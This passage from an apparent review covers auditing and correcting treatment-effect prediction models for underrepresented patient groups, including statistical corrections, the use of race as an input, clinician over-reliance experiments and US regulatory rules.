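An audit provides new information about how a group responds to treatment, and Persson and colleagues use it to correct a finished model. Hospitals can apply this correction even to a commercial model they can't retrain. The correction can remove a group's average error caused by pooling or regularisation, and by confounding too if the audit data come from a randomised trial.

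Subtracting the measured group error from every prediction in the group can make the predictions worse, because the measured error is partly chance. Suppose a model overestimates the benefit for patients with kidney disease by 2 points, and the audit's standard error is 3.6 points. Subtracting the measured error would remove the 2-point bias on average but add a random error of typically 3.6 points, so the predictions would more likely than not get worse.

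Persson and colleagues subtract only a fraction γ of the measured error. If the true bias is b and the standard error is σ, the expected squared bias after the correction is

(1 − γ)²b² + γ²σ²,

which is smallest when γ = b² / (b² + σ²).

For the kidney patients, the best γ is 0.24, which lowers the typical error from 2 points to about 1.7. Shrinking the correction makes it safer, but with so few patients it reduces the error only slightly. In the diabetes study, the error for Black patients was 3.0 mmol/mol, with a standard error of about 0.5. The best γ would be about 0.97, so applying the full correction was reasonable.

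Auditors don't know b and have to estimate γ from the measured error, so chance can still produce a correction where none is needed. A simpler rule is to subtract the full measured error if it is statistically significant and make no correction otherwise.

Persson and colleagues tested the corrections on held-out data from the Booking.com experiment. All of them cut the worst overestimate from more than four standard deviations to just over one. Subtracting the full error made the worst underestimate larger by nearly one standard deviation, but the more cautious versions avoided this. However, the smallest country in the data had 10,000 visits, far more than most trial subgroups have patients.

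Even an accurate correction shifts every prediction in the group by the same amount, so it can't fix errors that cancel out within the group. It can also lead to worse decisions. In the earlier stroke example, the model predicted that a blood thinner would prevent 6 strokes per 100 women over 75, and the audit found an error of 5. A shrunken correction would lower the prediction to about 1.7, below the hospital's threshold of 3. The model would then recommend the drug to none of these women, including any who would benefit enough to justify it. In an advertising dataset of 14 million records, Persson and colleagues found that the full correction reduced the profit from targeting more than the cautious versions did.

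### Correcting many overlapping groups

A woman over 75 with poor kidney function belongs to at least three groups, and correcting each one separately could count the same error three times. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, propose a method, Multi-CATE, that handles overlapping groups together:

1. Fit one outcome model to patients on drug A and another to patients on drug B, leaving some patients out.
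2. For the patients left out, calculate how far each observed outcome was from the prediction.
3. Fit a simple auditing model that tries to predict these errors from the patients' characteristics.
4. If it finds a pattern larger than a chosen tolerance α, adjust the outcome model slightly to reduce that pattern.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pattern exceeds α.
6. Subtract the corrected prediction for drug B from the corrected prediction for drug A.

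If the method works as intended, then for every group that the auditing model can describe,

|E[c(X) · (Y − m(X))]| ≤ α

on each drug. Here m(X) is the corrected prediction, and c(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups because the average covers all patients on the drug. If a group makes up a share p of them, the error in its average predicted effect can be as large as 2α/p. With α = 0.1 points, this limit is 0.2 points for the whole population but 4 points for a group that makes up 5% of it. A smaller α would lower the limit but require more data. A linear auditing model without interaction terms could also largely miss an error that affects only patients with one combination of age, sex and kidney function.

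Because the corrections cover so many groups, they should also work in hospitals with a different mix of patients. In simulations by Kern and colleagues, the method helped most when the training set was small and the mix changed a lot. With more data, ordinary learners performed about as well.

### Should race or ethnicity be an input?

Correcting predictions by ethnic group can lead to different recommendations for two patients whose records are otherwise identical. The argument for this is that the corrected predictions fit the group better. A model that leaves out ethnicity mostly applies the majority's formula to everyone, so it isn't neutral.

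Critics object that race is a social label and a poor substitute for biology. Even if race predicts a difference in treatment effect, the cause may be genes, income, or how regularly patients can get their tablets. A model given the group label could also learn a bias caused by unequal access to care as if it were a trait of the patients, as in the earlier example of the poorly insured group. Doctors might then keep treating the group differently even after its access improved.

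The example of the unrecorded enzyme variant shows where each side is right. The drug lowers blood sugar by 2 points in carriers and 10 in everyone else. Suppose it is worth taking only if it lowers blood sugar by at least 5 points.

- Without ancestry, the model predicts 9.5 for everyone. All patients get the drug, including the 76.5% of patients with African ancestry who gain only 2 points.
- With ancestry, it predicts 3.9 for patients with African ancestry. None of them get the drug, including the 23.5% who would gain 10 points.

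The label reduces the number of wrong decisions, but the remaining ones deny people a useful drug because of their ancestry. A genetic test would avoid both problems.

Kidney medicine has faced a similar choice. US laboratories used to raise the estimated kidney function of Black patients by a fixed percentage. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race, amid concern that the higher estimates could delay specialist care and transplants.

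Using race as a model input is easiest to defend when nobody can yet measure the direct cause and a randomised trial has shown that the effect differs between the groups. The diabetes correction for Black patients doesn't clearly meet the second condition, because it came from health records. Auditors need data on race to check whether the model works equally well across groups, even if the model doesn't use race as an input.

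### Combining a small trial with health records

Multi-CATE can also combine health records with trial data. Analysts fit the outcome models to a large set of records, which makes the estimates more precise but may bias them through confounding. They then run the correction steps on patients from a small randomised trial to correct any such bias.

Kern and colleagues tried this on data from the Women's Health Initiative, estimating the effect of hormone therapy on blood pressure from age and ethnicity. Even a small trial sample reduced the bias of models fitted to the observational data. Models fitted only to a small trial sample got the average effect about right but were less accurate about how it varied between women. The result is promising but indirect, because the "true" effects used for comparison were estimates from another part of the trial.

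However, the trial must include enough members of the group to measure the bias. With 500 kidney patients, the correction would be about as noisy as the audit. Kern and colleagues limited the number of correction steps to avoid fitting noise in small samples.

Sometimes a trial measures an effect modifier, such as the enzyme variant, that is missing from a hospital's records. *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation* (Yamin et al., 2026) presents a method for such cases that gives upper and lower limits on the effect instead of a single estimate.

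### Recruiting more patients from the group

Recruiting more of the group can reduce noise, and a randomised trial also removes confounding and ensures that some of the group's patients receive each drug. Even if the trial stays the same size, estimates for other patients become only slightly less precise. In the blood-thinner trial of 10,000 patients, 500 had severe kidney disease. If the researchers had recruited 2,000 such patients and 8,000 others, the 95% margin of error for the kidney patients would have halved from about 7 points to about 3.5, while the margin for everyone else would have grown only from 1.5 to 1.7. To estimate the average effect in the whole population, the researchers would weight the groups back to their usual proportions.

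Researchers could also run a separate trial in the group. A trial of 2,000 kidney patients would estimate their benefit as precisely as a general trial of 40,000. Neither design helps with an unrecorded effect modifier unless the researchers also measure it.

Recruitment isn't enough if patients later drop out. In *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026) developed a method that separates underrepresentation from dropout. They show that only two parts of an estimate's uncertainty can grow without limit. One grows when a group is common in the target population but rare in the trial, and the other when members of such a group tend to leave before the trial ends. The method finds the groups with the most uncertainty and the times when dropout harms the estimate most, so researchers know whether to recruit more people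 or keep in touch with them for longer.

### When to withhold a prediction

Liu and colleagues' method can also identify the people for whom a trial can't provide a precise estimate, and restrict the estimate to everyone else. They applied it to the job-training study to estimate how much training would raise employment among all eligible US adults. The estimated increase was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10.5 to 15.9. Leaving out the poorly represented groups made the interval 60% narrower, but the new estimate doesn't apply to them.

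A hospital could similarly switch off a model's predictions for a group if the trials never enrolled it, or if an audit found a large error but included too few patients to correct it. The usual fallback is the average trial result. With φ = 3, that average would typically be off by about 3 points for the kidney patients, including chance error, compared with about 3.6 for an estimate from their own 500 patients. With φ = 5, the estimate from their own patients would be more accurate. If the trial excluded them, applying the average to them is also an extrapolation, and the hospital has no reliable estimate.

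In *Robust causal inference under covariate shift via worst-case subpopulation treatment effects*, Jeong and Namkoong (2020) propose a more cautious summary, the lowest average effect in any subpopulation of a given size. The four patients in the first invented table had an average effect of +3, but the average for the worst-off half (+2 and −4) was −1. If the worst-case effect is above the treatment threshold, doctors can treat everyone in the population studied without relying on individual predictions.

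Withholding a prediction protects patients from a misleading number, but it means doctors must decide without the model when treating the patients with the least evidence. Some doctors may take a missing prediction as a reason not to treat. If the blood thinner works as well in kidney patients as in others, not giving it to 1,000 of them would lead to about 50 more strokes. If it doesn't work in them, they would avoid a needless risk of bleeding. The hospital wouldn't learn which was true, because its records would contain no kidney patients on the drug. Offering these patients a place in a randomised trial would produce the missing evidence.

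## Can clinicians catch the errors that remain?

Some errors will remain after the audit and the repairs, and a hospital may rely on its clinicians to catch them. Before a model goes into use, clinical experts can help design the subgroup audit, for example by naming likely effect modifiers and spotting confounding. At the bedside, a doctor can accept or override the prediction for one patient.

Hardly any research measures how well experts help with audits. Experiments on bedside decisions are more common, and their results are discouraging, though most concern diagnosis rather than treatment effects.

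### Expert advice before a model goes into use

A model can't use an effect modifier that nobody recorded, so someone who knows the drug or the disease has to suggest it. The COAG researchers' planned comparison of Black and other patients on warfarin shows how useful such advance knowledge can be.

Experts can only name factors that somebody has studied. Someone who knew only the European data on warfarin would have had no reason to suggest the variant near CYP2C9 that changes the dose Black patients need.

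Many of the effect modifiers that experts suggest are also wrong, or at least impossible to confirm. Age and sex are obvious candidates, but the reviews described earlier found few significant differences in effect, and many of the comparisons were too small to show whether a difference exists. An expert's list of modifiers is therefore useful for deciding what an audit should examine, but it is a poor reason to change a patient's prediction.

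Clinicians can probably help more with confounding, because they know why patients get one drug rather than another. An analyst can see in the UK diabetes records that patients who started SGLT2 inhibitors were younger. A doctor might add that colleagues avoid these drugs in frail patients, who can become dehydrated on them, and that the records rarely mention frailty. The auditors could then collect data on frailty or calculate how much it could distort the result. Researchers could test how well clinicians spot confounding by showing them the design of an old study based on health records, asking which way it was biased, and comparing their answers with a later randomised trial. Few studies seem to have done this.

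### An expert check of a depression model

AID-ME, a Canadian-led project on treating depression, provides a practical example of such a check. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts a patient's chance of remission on each of ten antidepressant treatments in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*. They trained it on data from 9,042 clinical trial patients, preferring trial data to health records partly because doctors' habits and unequal access to care can bias the records. They made no predictions for treatments that fewer than 100 patients had taken.

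The researchers then compared predicted and observed remission rates by age, sex and race. They looked for groups whose predicted rate was more than 5% below the observed rate, since underestimating a group's remission rate could put its members at a disadvantage. They found none among the groups with more than a small number of patients.

This check has three weaknesses. It leaves out the smallest groups, as any check of this kind must. Its 5% limit is also hard to test, because even if it means percentage points, a group needs about 380 patients before its observed remission rate has a margin of error that small. Finally, the check does not cover overestimates, although a model that overestimates how well a drug works for one group will steer that group toward it.

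The most serious weakness of the check is that it tests predicted outcomes, not treatment effects. Suppose that among patients over 65, half take drug A and half take drug B, and the true remission rates are 45% on A and 35% on B. A model that predicts 35% on A and 45% on B gets the average of 40% right, so it passes the check even though it recommends the worse drug for all of these patients.

Benrimoh and colleagues also tested whether the model behaved plausibly. When they increased the level of suicidal thoughts in a patient's input data, the predicted chance of remission fell, as earlier research would suggest. This test can expose a badly broken model, but suicidal thoughts might lower the chance of remission equally on all ten treatments. To judge a predicted treatment effect, an expert would have to say whether suicidal thoughts should change the difference in remission chances between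 two drugs, and psychiatrists know much less about that.

Plausibility is also a weak test because people can usually think of a reason for a result they have already seen. Before seeing the model's predictions, experts should therefore write down which effects they would find credible.

### Why experience doesn't expose a wrong predicted effect

Even after years of using a treatment-effect model, doctors mostly don't learn where it goes wrong, because they never see how a patient would have done on the other drug.

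The first section's invented table includes two 78-year-old women with poor kidney function, who on average do 1 point better on drug B. If the model wrongly predicts that drug A is 4 points better, their doctor prescribes A, and their blood sugar falls by 6 and 12 points. The average fall of 9 looks like a success, and the doctor has no way of knowing that both women would have had a fall of 10 on drug B.

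The problem is worse with patients a doctor rarely sees. Suppose a model predicts that a blood thinner will cut the risk of stroke from 20% to 15% in patients with severe kidney disease, when in fact it does nothing for them. A doctor who treats 20 such patients in a year would see four or more strokes 59% of the time. She would still see four or more 35% of the time if the model were right, so a year's experience gives her very little evidence of the error.

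By the earlier power calculation, a trial would need about 2,000 of these patients, half of them untreated, to detect the error reliably. A clinician who sees 20 such patients a year would need 100 years to see that many.

Doctors can catch errors that don't depend on the missing outcome, such as the model using an old kidney test or recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. The next question is how reliably they override bad advice when they have the knowledge to recognise it.

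### What happened when researchers planted wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios: five without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. The researchers invented the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

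| Advice shown | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Good recommendation | 0.384 |
| Bad recommendation | 0.299 |
| Bad recommendation, with the patient features said to explain it | 0.262 |

Good advice didn't significantly improve clinicians' choices, and bad advice made them worse. A psychiatrist could have recognised the errors. For example, one bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, though guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was good, bad or absent.

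The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good recommendations than by following bad ones. With advice, they averaged 0.356, but they would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation, including the bad ones.

The study by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that explanations didn't protect clinicians from bad recommendations. The researchers also conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but the evidence for this is thin. Clinicians scored 0.262 when a bad recommendation came with a list of patient features, significantly lower than with no advice. But they scored 0.298 when a bad recommendation had no explanation, and the difference between these two scores is about the size of its standard error.

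In the same study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who weren't familiar with it at all. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy and higher confidence, so the difference may not reflect healthy scepticism. Some of these participants may not have been paying attention, since someone picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid each person with a $20 gift card.

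A larger experiment, published in 2023, used model errors tied to particular groups of patients. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them for the cause. Some of the AI models in the experiment were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

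| Help shown | Change in accuracy from 73% without help |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have made the bias easy to spot, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in the patients over 80. Showing them to clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, and that gain could be due to chance.

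This is the most relevant of the older experiments, because the predictions were systematically wrong for one age group and clinicians mostly failed to notice. The bias was cruder than anything a careful developer would release, and clinicians may take more care with real patients than in a survey. But these clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's history and could have worked out the answer themselves, whereas a doctor looking at a predicted treatment effect has nothing comparable to check it against.

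### More recent evidence on over-reliance

In August 2026, DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* reported two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classifications of patients over their own evidence. In one of them, the treatment did nothing. An audit is meant to prevent a similar situation, in which a model predicts that some patients will benefit and others won't when there is no real difference between them.

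Explanations haven't done much better since 2023. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant.

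Another approach is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a randomised trial of a nudge meant to do this for doctors who use a chatbot to make diagnoses. The nudge combines a statement of the AI's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to DecenTrialz's listing of the trial.

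A green light that encourages doctors to trust a model could backfire for an underrepresented group, even if it helps with diagnosis. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for women over 75, and a model that has pulled a small group's estimated treatment effect toward the average can report high confidence in a wrong estimate. The green light would then make doctors less careful with the patients whose predictions most need checking. It would be more useful to display the audit result for the patient's own group, including its uncertainty.

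Before installing a model, hospitals can measure how much clinicians over-rely on it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for ten insulin-dosing recommendations so that they made no sense, didn't tell the doctors, and compared the doctors' decisions with and without the faulty explanations. Auditors could run a similar test by planting errors in the predicted treatment effects for the groups they worry about.

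### PETRUSHKA: a tool that helped in primary care

Survey experiments can't show whether patients do better when real doctors use a tool. Researchers have run trials of two tools for choosing antidepressants.

PETRUSHKA, described in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025), is a web-based tool that a doctor and patient use together. The doctor can first exclude drugs that are unsuitable because of the patient's medical history. The patient then says which side effects she most wants to avoid, and the tool suggests three drugs, hiding their names until she and the doctor have picked one. The ranking gives equal weight to predicted symptoms, the predicted chance of stopping the drug, and side effects.

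Andrea Cipriani and colleagues tested the PETRUSHKA decision-support tool on 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK and published the results in *JAMA* in March 2026. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. The tool also greatly changed which drugs patients were prescribed. According to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026), 52% of the usual-care patients got sertraline, while the most common drugs in the PETRUSHKA group were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine.

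The evidence that patients also felt better is weaker. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group rated their own depression as milder at 24 weeks, but they knew which group they were in, and only 129 patients in each group provided a score. Assessors who didn't know which patients were in which group found no significant difference.

The tool seemed to help less in psychiatric care than in primary care. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 36 of 226 primary care patients stopped treatment when the tool was used, compared with 66 of 234 when it was not. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists may gain less because they already know more of the drugs. An accompanying editorial adds that patients who see a specialist may be more determined to continue treatment.

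Both explanations may be premature. Subtracting the primary-care patients from the totals leaves only 33 treated by psychiatrists. Of these, 5 of the 15 with the tool stopped, compared with 3 of the 18 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out either a benefit about as large as the one in primary care or serious harm.

The PETRUSHKA trial can't show whether the predictions themselves helped. Cipriani told HCPLive, in *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, that the design can't separate the effect of better matching drugs to patients from the effect of asking patients what they prefer. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so the result isn't evidence that doctors and patients would have caught them.

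### Would PETRUSHKA's users notice an error for an ethnic group?

The tool asks for a patient's ethnicity, and a doctor might reasonably assume that it uses the answer to compare drugs. For symptoms, it apparently doesn't. Ostinelli and colleagues give the calculation as

predicted outcome on drug X = predicted outcome on fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine.

The prediction for fluoxetine comes from the health records of 187,757 patients in England and can depend on ethnicity. The relative effects come from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants, and the characteristics listed for that part of the model are age, sex and measures of depression. When the tool compares two drugs, the fluoxetine term cancels out, so ethnicity doesn't affect the comparison. To predict the chance of stopping a drug, the tool applies the same odds ratios to everyone.

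The tool pools all ethnic groups when it estimates how drugs differ. That may well be the best available choice, for the reasons given earlier, but nobody at the bedside can see that the tool makes this assumption.

If the assumption is wrong, the doctor probably couldn't tell. Ostinelli and colleagues mention a variant of CYP2D6, a gene for a drug-processing enzyme, that 42% of East Asian people and 3% of Europeans have. They suggest adding such variants to the tool in future. Until then, the tool can't account for the variant, and the doctor can't tell which patients have it without a genetic test.

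The trial provides little evidence about underrepresented groups. ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), the trial's UK registration, lists no outcome by ethnic group. The accounts in Psychiatric News and Psychiatric Times compare only settings and countries. According to the registration, the trial also excluded pregnant women, people over 74 and, in the UK, people who can't complete questionnaires in English.

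A breakdown by ethnicity would have been inconclusive for any small group. A group making up 10% of the patients analysed would have about 25 in each arm, so the standard error of the tool's effect in that group would be 12 percentage points, more than the benefit seen in the trial. In another interview, HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD* (2026), Cipriani warned against automatically trusting predictions for people unlike those whose data were used to build a model.

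### AID-ME: too few patients to say

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested their own model as part of a system that also includes regular questionnaires and step-by-step treatment guidelines. They randomised 47 clinicians either to use the whole system or to get only guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results. Funding ran out early, and the analysis covers 61 patients. Of the 42 whose clinicians had the system, 12 recovered, compared with none of the other 19 (P = 0.01).

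That result is fragile. The researchers would have expected about 10% of the comparison group to recover, and at that rate there is a 14% chance that none of 19 patients would. If two had recovered, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The test also treats patients of the same clinician as independent, although one good clinician could account for several recoveries.

The trial provides even less evidence on whether clinicians catch errors. About two-thirds of clinicians with the system opened the AI's predictions at the first visit, but the article doesn't report how often they followed the predictions. It also doesn't report results by race. About three-quarters of the patients were White, and the researchers merged everyone else into a single group to protect their privacy. That group had ten patients with the system and five without it.

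### The case for clinical judgement, and its limits

Doctors still shouldn't follow a model blindly. A doctor often knows things that are missing from the model's inputs, such as that a patient keeps forgetting her tablets or has had several falls. Patients also differ in what they want. If a blood thinner prevents 3 strokes per 100 patients, one person may accept the risk of bleeding and another may not, and a treatment-effect estimate can't determine which choice is right for them. Someone also has to explain the decision to the patient and take responsibility for it, which is part of the reason for legal duties of human oversight.

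These are good reasons to have a doctor make the final decision, but not to expect her to notice that a predicted effect is 5 points too high for everyone with kidney disease. Her extra knowledge is about one patient, and this kind of error affects a whole group.

Doctors may also share the model's mistakes. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the Michigan study, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on such data could learn that women have a lower risk. Doctors who also underdiagnose it in women would find the model's predictions sensible.

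Even a doctor with some ability to recognise errors can make matters worse by overriding. Suppose there are two treatments, so that rejecting a right recommendation always means choosing the wrong one. If the model is wrong for a share e of patients, and the doctor overrides a share h of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones, she improves matters only if

e · h > (1 − e) · f.

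Take a doctor who overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

| Per 100 patients | Majority | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the model | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong ones the doctor corrects | 4 | 16 |
| Right ones the doctor spoils | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong treatments in the end | 24 | 36 |

Her judgement is equally good in both groups, but her overrides help the small group slightly and harm the majority a lot. To break even, she would have to override wrong recommendations at nine times the rate of right ones in the majority, but at only one and a half times the rate in the small group. This suggests that hospitals should encourage overrides where an audit has found the model to be weak and discourage them elsewhere. It also shows how little a doctor can do to correct a bad model's errors, since 36 of the 100 patients in the small group still get the wrong treatment.

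### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital could go further and let the model make recommendations only when its prediction is fairly certain, leaving the other cases to a clinician. For example, the model could recommend treatment if the 95% interval for the predicted effect lies entirely above the treatment threshold, and recommend against it if the interval lies entirely below. If the interval includes the threshold, the clinician would decide without a recommendation.

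Passing cases to doctors reduces errors only if doctors do better than the model on those cases. Suppose the rule passes on 30 of every 100 patients, and the model alone would be wrong about 12 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. Without the rule, 19 patients get the wrong treatment. With it, the total falls to 16 if doctors are wrong about 30% of the cases passed to them, but rises to 22 if they are wrong about half. Doctors' average accuracy is the wrong figure to use here because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for doctors too.

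The rule also depends on intervals that reflect the greater uncertainty about small groups. In the blood-thinner trial, the 95% interval for the benefit was about ±1.5 points for most patients and ±6.6 for those with severe kidney disease. Suppose the model predicts a benefit of 5 points for everyone and the threshold is 3. If the model used the majority's interval (3.5 to 6.5) for kidney patients, it would recommend the drug without referring any of them to a doctor, even if the drug did nothing for them. It would refer all of them if it used their own interval (−1.6 to 11.6), which includes the threshold.

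At that point the rule has switched the model off for the whole group, and the doctor has no better evidence than the model had. Passing the case to her helps if she can add something, for instance by ordering a genetic test, asking a kidney specialist or offering the patient a place in a trial. Otherwise the decision is just as uncertain, and she may not realize it.

The rule works better for predictions that are precise but close to the threshold. If the expected benefit is between 2.5 and 3.5 strokes prevented per 100 patients and the threshold is 3, neither treating nor withholding treatment can be far wrong on average. The decision can then reasonably depend on the patient's preferences, which a doctor can best find out by talking with the patient.

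Neither PETRUSHKA nor AID-ME tested a rule like this, because clinicians made the final choice in every case. A randomised drug trial could test one with little extra work. Before each patient's treatment is allocated, the doctor would record which treatment they would have chosen. By chance, about half of the patients would then get their doctor's choice and about half would get the model's, so researchers could estimate how well each set of choices works in the cases that the rule would pass to doctors. For a small group, this estimate would be as imprecise as the audit's.

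## What do regulators and reporting guidelines require before use?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom expressly requires a subgroup audit of predicted treatment effects. Some rules cover related matters, such as representative data, results by group or human oversight. Much of what regulators publish is advice. For example, "should" in guidance from FDA, the US regulator, means a recommendation, not a requirement.

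### United States: when a drug-selection tool is a medical device

A model that recommends drugs may never reach FDA for review. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the four conditions for this exemption, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor or gene sequencer.
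- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgement.
- She can review the basis for each recommendation herself, so she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing their data well enough for a doctor to judge whether her patients are represented, including by sex and ethnicity. It also recommends that they describe their validation results and identify groups in which the algorithm is untested or performs unevenly. This is close to what a subgroup audit would report. But software that meets all four conditions isn't a device, so FDA doesn't check whether the results are sound or the groups large enough.

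In two of FDA's examples, whether a tool counts as a device depends on what it discloses to the doctor. One tool ranks cancer drugs using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. It is exempt if the doctor gets the full study reports and can see which studies best match her patient. Another tool ranks depression treatments similarly, but it is a device because it provides neither. The exemption doesn't require the first tool's rankings to be more accurate than the second's, and the experiments on planted errors give little reason to think doctors would notice if they weren't.

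The first condition could also discourage makers from adding useful genetic data. In the earlier example of an unrecorded enzyme variant, a genetic test would have removed the error. But FDA treats software that analyses a patient's file of sequenced variants as a device. A tool that uses a single result from an authorised test can stay exempt, but makers who want to avoid review still have some reason to leave out genetic data.

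FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. It is final but not binding. On January 7, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

### What FDA advises for AI devices

If a tool is a device, its maker generally needs FDA's authorisation to sell it, unless the type of device is exempt or FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirement. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA advises makers to plan analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics and clinical site, and to report performance in important groups on the label. FDA also advises that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that at least three sites in different parts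 of the US may be appropriate.

The draft doesn't set a minimum group size. A group needs enough patients for adequate statistical power only if the maker claims something specific about that group. Otherwise, FDA advises "reasonable numbers" of patients, so that the results have some meaning. Suppose a maker tests the blood-thinner model on 100 patients with severe kidney disease, 50 in each arm. If 20% of patients in each arm have a stroke, the minimum detectable error is about 22 percentage points, which is larger than their 20% risk of stroke.

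The draft also fits outcome prediction better than treatment effects. It describes testing a device against a reference standard, the best available truth about each patient's condition. A cancer detector can be checked against a biopsy, but no such standard exists for an individual treatment effect. The suggested measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, are also mostly for diagnosis. FDA lists clinical outcome studies as possible evidence, so a maker could submit a proper audit based on a randomised trial. But the maker could also follow the draft's advice on groups without ever testing a predicted effect.

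Companies can't be sure when FDA will finalize the draft. The final version is on FDA's B-list for fiscal year 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance to publish "as resources permit". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, so a final version may follow.

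### A trial diversity law that isn't yet in effect

In December 2022 Congress required drug and device companies to submit diversity action plans for certain pivotal trials. In each plan, the company sets enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, and explains how it will meet them. The law has not been repealed, but companies don't yet have to comply. According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), the requirement applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance.

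FDA published draft guidance on diversity action plans in June 2024. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* reports that the agency took it down after an executive order against diversity programmes. A court order then forced the government to restore the page, and the guidance, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), is still marked as a draft. *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), by the trial recruitment company DecenTrialz, reports that FDA missed a deadline of about June 2025 for the final version and that companies voluntarily submitted several hundred plans in fiscal 2023 and 2024.

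In December 2025 the FDA finalised separate guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends that drug trials enrol a representative population. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that the guidance covers race, sex, age and ethnicity without mentioning diversity, and that it also covers non-demographic characteristics. Including these characteristics could help patients with kidney disease, whom trials often exclude for medical reasons.

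A trial could comply fully with either document and match the population perfectly, yet still include too few patients from a small group for a useful audit. Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reports that the draft goals apply to global research programmes but set targets from US population data. A company might therefore meet its target for Asian patients mostly by enrolling people who live in Asia.

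### The US rule for hospitals

The US health department's non-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, binds hospitals, other care providers and insurers that receive federal health funding and use these tools, but not the tools' makers. It bans them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools, according to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, an unofficial copy checked in February 2026. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban took effect in July 2024, and the other two duties in May 2025.

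The rule covers drug-selection tools because the department interprets it broadly to include treatment planning, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) points out. But it doesn't require hospitals to test a tool's accuracy by patient group, and it doesn't define "reasonable efforts" numerically.

The duty to identify tools also depends on what goes into a model, not how well it works. Hospitals might not have to identify a model that leaves out ancestry and is therefore wrong for most patients with African ancestry, but they would have to identify a corrected version that includes it. In practice most models use age or sex, so hospitals would have to identify them anyway, but they might then look for age or sex discrimination and miss the error by ancestry. The general ban still applies, but somebody would have to discover the error first.

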